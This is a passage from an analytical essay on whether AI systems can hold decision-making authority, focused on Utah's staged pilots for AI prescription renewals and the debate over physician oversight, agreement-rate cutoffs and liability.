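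Huq concludes that people might instead have a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". This supports the case for an AI judge less than it seems to, because Huq leaves out many of the questions that civil and criminal trials decide, on the ground that they involve values. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, similarly argue that decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations, so the flaws of human judges don't by themselves show that machines would be better. A society could also adopt the right without deriving it from first principles. Shany (2023) finds that new human rights have gained recognition in practice through moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support.

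### Line calls, loans and traffic tickets

Accuracy comes closer to being enough in some roles than in others:

| Role | Cost of a mistake | Consent | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling tennis balls in or out | A point | Players enter knowing the rules | Little need for one |
| Approving a small loan | The applicant waits or pays more elsewhere | The applicant chooses the lender | A staff member, or another lender |
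| Deciding a traffic ticket | A fine | The court can ask the driver first | A human judge can hear the case again |
| Sentencing for a crime | Years in prison | None, normally | Slow, and the person may be in prison meanwhile |

Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic calling in 2025. A tennis ball is either in or out, and a replay shows the players why the system made its call. Accuracy is almost the only thing anyone wants from a line judge, so it gave the organisers nearly all the reason they needed to switch. Even so, the system got the right to make calls from the organisers' decision to adopt it, and a spectator with a better camera would not have that right.

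A lender already has the right, within the law, to decide who borrows its money. It doesn't need authority over applicants, because it isn't ordering them to do anything. It can therefore leave a small loan decision to a program that predicts repayment well, though it still owes a refused applicant whatever reasons the law requires. The decision becomes more like a judge's when someone needs a mortgage and every lender uses the same program, because the applicant then has no alternative.

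In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests that courts start with minor cases. Lat, a legal journalist who was about to contest a traffic ticket, would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot". A pilot programme could require the parties' consent and let them appeal to a human judge. If the AI were more accurate than any human, some of those appeals would turn right rulings into wrong ones, but for traffic fines, letting people have a human make the final decision is worth those errors. Volokh would begin with arbitration, where a consumer group and a business group could agree on test cases and acceptable results before anyone used the system.

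High stakes strengthen both sides of the argument. A wrong sentence takes years of freedom from someone, so greater accuracy matters far more in a criminal court than on a tennis court. But the defendant hasn't agreed to the process, and the AI's accuracy is also hardest to establish there, because people disagree deeply about what makes a sentence right. A court could let defendants choose the AI, but the choice would mean little if a defendant in jail could either have a ruling from the AI today or wait eighteen months for a human judge.

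## Licensing clinical AI in stages

New doctors in the United States work under senior doctors for years, even after their last exam. The senior doctors let them do more as they show that they can. A regulator can treat an AI system similarly by granting it provisional authority, which is revocable permission to do a limited set of tasks for a limited time, under review.

Utah began licensing clinical AI in stages in January 2026, with a system that renews prescriptions. The state's pilots have three stages, and doctors check less of the system's work at each one. This could be an alternative to deciding on one score, or it could repeat that decision at each stage, depending on what a system has to do to advance and what happens if it gets worse afterwards.

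### A year without enforcement

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. Banta (2026), in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*, describes this as a learn-as-it-goes approach, in which officials watch the technology in use before deciding what rules it needs.

The first medical pilot is with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules against the company for 12 months. This does not give the system a licence. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and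 the ordinary law then applies again. The system's authority is therefore much easier to withdraw than a doctor's, since a doctor would normally get a hearing before losing a licence.

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. It then asks whether the drug is working and whether the patient has had side effects, taken other medicines or developed new conditions. If everything fits the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

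The AI system may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. It must pass a case to a doctor when the information conflicts or the case is too complicated, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back for a doctor to review.

Legion's pilot covers psychiatric drugs and has a narrower scope. The Utah Department of Commerce lists antidepressants such as SSRIs among the drugs Legion may renew, and excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines. The system must hand over to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

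These limits probably protect patients as much as any test does. A doctor has already chosen each drug and its dose, so the worst mistake the system can make is to continue a treatment that should have stopped. That can be serious, but a practising doctor could make many more kinds of mistakes.

### How a system moves up

The third pilot, which began in the autumn, lets the company Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes its stages, which the table lists beside those of the two earlier pilots.

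| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing about 190 common drugs | Renewing psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions and refills for acne |
| A doctor approves each decision first | 250 patients | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews each decision afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Doctors review a sample | 5 to 10% each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |

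To complete its first two stages, Legion needs agreement rates above 98 percent and then above 99 percent. Doctronic's agreement lists things to measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, how many requests the AI approves and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but sets no cutoffs for them. Officials therefore have to judge for themselves when the system is ready.

Legion's rule repeats the cutoff with a higher number the second time, while Doctronic's replaces it with officials' discretion. Legion's rule has the usual advantages of a published number, but officials watching Doctronic can consider what kind of mistakes it makes. Doctronic must also report agreement separately for approvals and refusals, so officials can distinguish a system that wrongly refuses too many people from one that wrongly approves too many. A state could combine the two rules by setting a minimum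 agreement rate and separately judging how dangerous the disagreements were.

Even where staging repeats the cutoff at each stage, each pass gives the system less new authority than a single cutoff would. Suppose a system that wrongly renews 1 percent of prescriptions passes the first stage. If it then had full authority and handled 50,000 requests a year, 500 patients would get a drug they should have stopped taking. If it handled only 1,000 requests in a second stage, about 10 patients would, and a doctor would review each of those decisions soon afterwards.

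The evidence also comes from the job itself. Utah required doctors to check Doctronic's first 250 patients, even though the company had cited a strong result in its application. In its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, co-written by its chief executive, Doctronic's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time. An institution that relied on a single score might have accepted that figure, although treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure pill.

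### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They worried that the system would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight, and wrote that financial motives must not override the duty to protect patients. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard of care. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the members also thought the state should have consulted them.

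The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office pointed out that the pilot was still in its first stage, in which a doctor approved every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to examine the data with them, but complained in a footnote that members had written the letter outside a public meeting.

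The reply is convincing about April, because if a doctor really was checking every renewal, patients were in little more danger than usual. It is much less convincing about the later stages, which seem to be what the board feared. The state said that "consistent safety must be demonstrated" before doctors stop approving renewals in advance, but the agreement gave no number, so the board could not know what would count as consistent safety. The state was asking the board to trust the judgement of officials who had not consulted it. With a rule like Legion's, the two sides could at least have argued about whether 98 percent was high enough.

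The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months and two monthly reports. The reported disagreements between the AI and the doctors posed anywhere from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found potential weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

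That order makes sense for protecting patients, but it makes the pilot harder to judge. For several months the state didn't know how much patients gained, so it could assess only whether the risk was small, not whether the benefit justified it.

### What the system couldn't see

Critics had also objected that Doctronic doesn't see a patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed this objection in its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026). Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient has collected, but not last month's kidney test, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, or a hospital's note that the patient should stop taking one of those drugs.

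The office replied that ordinary renewals are often based on no more information. Busy clinics approve refills in batches, and a Utah pharmacist can supply an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. But it admitted that the comparison is limited, because a pharmacist may know the customer and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. It also accepted that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

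The office considered a strict rule, under which the system could renew a drug only if it could get the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. The office rejected this because it would reduce access, noting that about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or accept the appointment, and record why they declined. I find the argument about access weaker than it looks, because patients with no doctor could still have met the strict rule by accepting the free appointment. The rule would have excluded only patients who refused the appointment and whose records the system couldn't get.

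The office also relied on the drug list, which it said already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memo proposed requiring current laboratory results before a refill for patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. These changes are sensible, but they suggest the original list was less safe than the office had assumed.

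Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office also proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

Provisional authority worked roughly as it should here. No exam of the AI would have revealed a problem with the terms of service, and doctors comparing their decisions with the system's might never have questioned the drug list. People found these problems because the pilot was public, limited and open to change. The board deserves some credit, since its members were among those who had raised concerns about specific drugs.

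### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah went further despite the dispute. By July, the FDA had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). On 5 October the state announced more health pilots. It signed contracts with companies and with two large hospital systems, the University of Utah's and Intermountain's, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

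Nolla's pilot is the biggest step, because the system decides on a treatment that no doctor has already chosen. The system works from photographs of the patient's face and answers to structured medical questions, and can pick only from treatments approved in advance. The pilot serves adults, offers creams and gels but no pills, and doesn't treat severe acne.

Nolla reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in real cases. A system that agreed with doctors exactly 96 percent of the time would almost certainly fail Legion's first stage. That wouldn't make it more dangerous, because doctors can reasonably choose different creams for the same face, and the wrong cream usually does less harm than the wrong antidepressant. Agreement rates for different jobs therefore can't be judged by the same standard.

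The first stage covers only 100 patients, although the system has more to decide than Doctronic's. Even if doctors found no failures among those 100, the true failure rate could be about 3 percent. That may be acceptable for mild acne. If Utah later allowed first prescriptions for heart disease, it would need a far longer first stage.

The state did improve the contract. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may not disclaim liability for medical harm from the system's outputs, and must show the state its terms of service before launch. The agreement allows outside auditors, vetted by the office, to check the statistics. Nolla's 12-month term begins when patients can first use the service. Doctronic's began on signing, so its first term ended in October 2026 after only about nine months of use,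 though the company could ask for one extension of up to a year.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own laws but not federal ones. The acne system might be a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and federal law may allow only a licensed human to write the prescription. If either restriction applies, Utah's staged licensing depends partly on a federal agency choosing not to act.

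### Three designs for a licence

Utah negotiates each agreement separately. Several authors have instead proposed general licensing systems, which differ mainly in what happens before and after a test.

Bressman and colleagues (2025) would license clinical AI much as states license clinicians, with a test as one requirement among several and a licence that covers a defined scope of practice. This fits language models better than ordinary device regulation does, since a device usually has one purpose and a language model responds to almost any question. The difficult part is finding AI equivalents for the requirements placed on human clinicians. Utah's first stage is an obvious equivalent of supervised practice, but a character reference has no equivalent for a program.

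Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) propose starting with a demanding cutoff. A system would need at least the median human score on all three exams that American doctors take for their licence. That median is well above the pass mark, because most candidates pass. The system would then work under supervision before getting a licence that is limited in scope and needs renewal.

I doubt this cutoff would be a useful test of general-purpose models. Leading ones have correctly answered about nine in ten questions in the style of these exams since late 2023, and in the Oxford chatbot study, models with high exam scores produced poor results when ordinary people used them. The cutoff would also exclude some good specialised systems. IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, can't answer a question about pregnancy and doesn't need to. It would make more sense to require the exams only for systems that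 claim to cover a doctor's full range of work. The supervised stage and the renewals are the stronger parts of the proposal.

The Cicero Institute, a think tank in Texas, has written a model bill for state legislatures that uses "human benchmarks", sets deadlines and provides for automatic provisional licences. Comparing a system with the people who do the work now is a good idea, but the result depends heavily on which people are chosen and their working conditions. A system could outperform an exhausted doctor clearing a hundred refill requests at night and do worse than the same doctor with ten minutes per patient.

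The deadlines remove a regulator's incentive to stall. People will blame the regulator for approving a bad system, but hardly anyone notices the patients who went without care because approval took three years. In Utah, permission expires unless the state extends it, so delay errs towards caution. If a licence is instead granted automatically when the regulator runs out of time, an overworked office will let through systems that nobody has properly examined, and companies could make that more likely by all applying at once. A legislature could keep the deadline without this risk by making the automatic licence cover only Utah's first stage, in which a doctor approves every decision.

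The *Clinical AI Services Act* is another model bill, from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts bills for state lawmakers. It licenses a company instead of a program, so any discipline falls on a party with money to lose. The bill also counts failing to escalate a case as an adverse event if a patient suffers serious harm or is put at serious risk of it. This is useful because an agreement rate can easily miss a case that the system should have escalated.

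### When a doctor's check makes things worse

All these plans assume that a doctor's supervision makes a system safer. An article in the medical journal *JAMA* argued in August 2026 that mandatory physician oversight can worsen results. The American Medical Association defended oversight in its reply.

The same arithmetic applies here as to human reviews of housing refusals. Let *e* be the share of decisions the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those mistakes that the doctor corrects, and *b* the share of right decisions that the doctor changes to wrong ones. The check reduces the number of mistakes only if

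*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *b*.

Suppose a doctor reviews an AI's decisions and corrects half of its mistakes. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, the review reduces total errors as long as the doctor changes fewer than 5.6 percent of the AI's correct decisions to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong only 1 percent of the time, that limit falls to about 0.5 percent. A doctor who reduced errors when supervising a weak system can therefore add errors when supervising a strong one, even if the doctor is just as careful.

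There is some evidence that this could happen. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 percent for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could consult it evidently had better answers available and often didn't use them. But the cases were already neatly written up, which is where language models do best, and the doctors were using GPT-4 as a tool, not approving its decisions. In Doctronic's own study, expert reviewers preferred its diagnosis in 36.1 percent of the cases where it differed from the clinician's. So the AI isn't always wrong when the two disagree, although a company's study of its own product is weak evidence of how often it is.

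The strongest reply on the doctors' side is again that some mistakes do more harm than others. Wrongly blocking a renewal usually means an extra appointment for the patient, while catching one that would have caused internal bleeding may save a life. If catching one bad renewal is worth 20 needless appointments, the doctor in the second example could overturn up to about 10 percent of the correct decisions and still do more good than harm. Delay also does harm, because some patients will stop taking their drugs while they wait. Utah's office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Many of them had a valid prescription and didn't follow it, so faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths.

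Both sides could be right about different stages. Early on, nobody knows *e*, and the only way to find out is to have doctors check the AI's answers. Later, the state could measure whether the check still helps by sending disagreements to a second doctor who doesn't know which answer came from the AI. If the second doctor mostly sides with the AI, requiring the check no longer protects patients. The state should drop the requirement for those cases and keep it for the ones where doctors still catch errors.

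A nominal check is worse than either. Utah's licensing division agreed not to discipline Doctronic's doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI authorised, so in the later stages a patient may see a doctor's name on a prescription that the doctor has never looked at. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind the pilots, summed up the Doctronic pilot as "doctor, not device". That description fits the first stage well but hardly applies to the third.

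### Which weaknesses the stages remove

Carry-over improves most, because the system is doing the actual job with real patients. But the pilot's patients still aren't a perfect match for later ones. People who sign up early for an AI prescription service may be younger or more confident with technology, and Utah's office acknowledges that it doesn't know how self-selected the pilot's users are.

Staging improves construct validity less than one might expect. The stages test whether the system makes the same decisions as a doctor, but in most of these reviews the doctor probably has the same incomplete file. If a patient's kidneys are failing, but this isn't in the pharmacy records and the patient doesn't mention it, the system and the doctor will make the same mistake, which counts as agreement. More stages won't fix this, so somebody has to find out what happened to the patients, for example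 by checking how many were hospitalized. Doctronic must report bad outcomes, but only those it becomes aware of.

Staged licensing may even increase the pressure on the score, because a company that needs more than 98 percent agreement to reach the next stage has a reason to want reviewers who will agree with its system. Doctronic's agreement doesn't require the reviewing doctors to be independent of the company, and one of the doctors overseeing Nolla's pilot is also Nolla's chief medical adviser. That doesn't mean anyone is biased, but a candidate's employer wouldn't be allowed to mark a bar exam. Utah seems to have recognised the problem, since its October programme includes outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

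Licensing in stages also depends on the system staying the same from the first stage to the third. Doctronic proposes to improve its AI continuously by training it on clinical outcomes, and the agreement doesn't require a changed system to start again at the first stage. Monthly sampling might reveal a bad update, but slowly. Suppose the system handles 1,500 renewals a month, doctors review 10 percent of them, and an update raises the disagreement rate from 1 to 3 percent. If four disagreements in a month trigger an investigation, the state has about a two in three chance of noticing in the first month, after the worse version has handled 1,500 renewals. The company also plans to have a language model review every conversation, including those doctors don't check, but a model may well miss mistakes that another model makes.

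In Utah, the system's authority to decide comes from an elected legislature, which gave the office its powers, and from the patients, who consent and can ask for a doctor. That is a better basis for authority than an agreement rate or any other score. The medical board can still dispute whether the office used its powers wisely.

Licensing in stages works only if the state is willing to withdraw permission. That is easy with 250 patients but much harder once tens of thousands rely on the service, because most of the state's counties are short of doctors and ending the pilot would leave those patients waiting for one. Utah's office may cancel its agreement with Doctronic for any reason, but no result requires it to. While few patients would be affected, the office could set thresholds that would return the system to the first stage, such as a number of serious harms or a drop in how often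 the system agrees with doctors.
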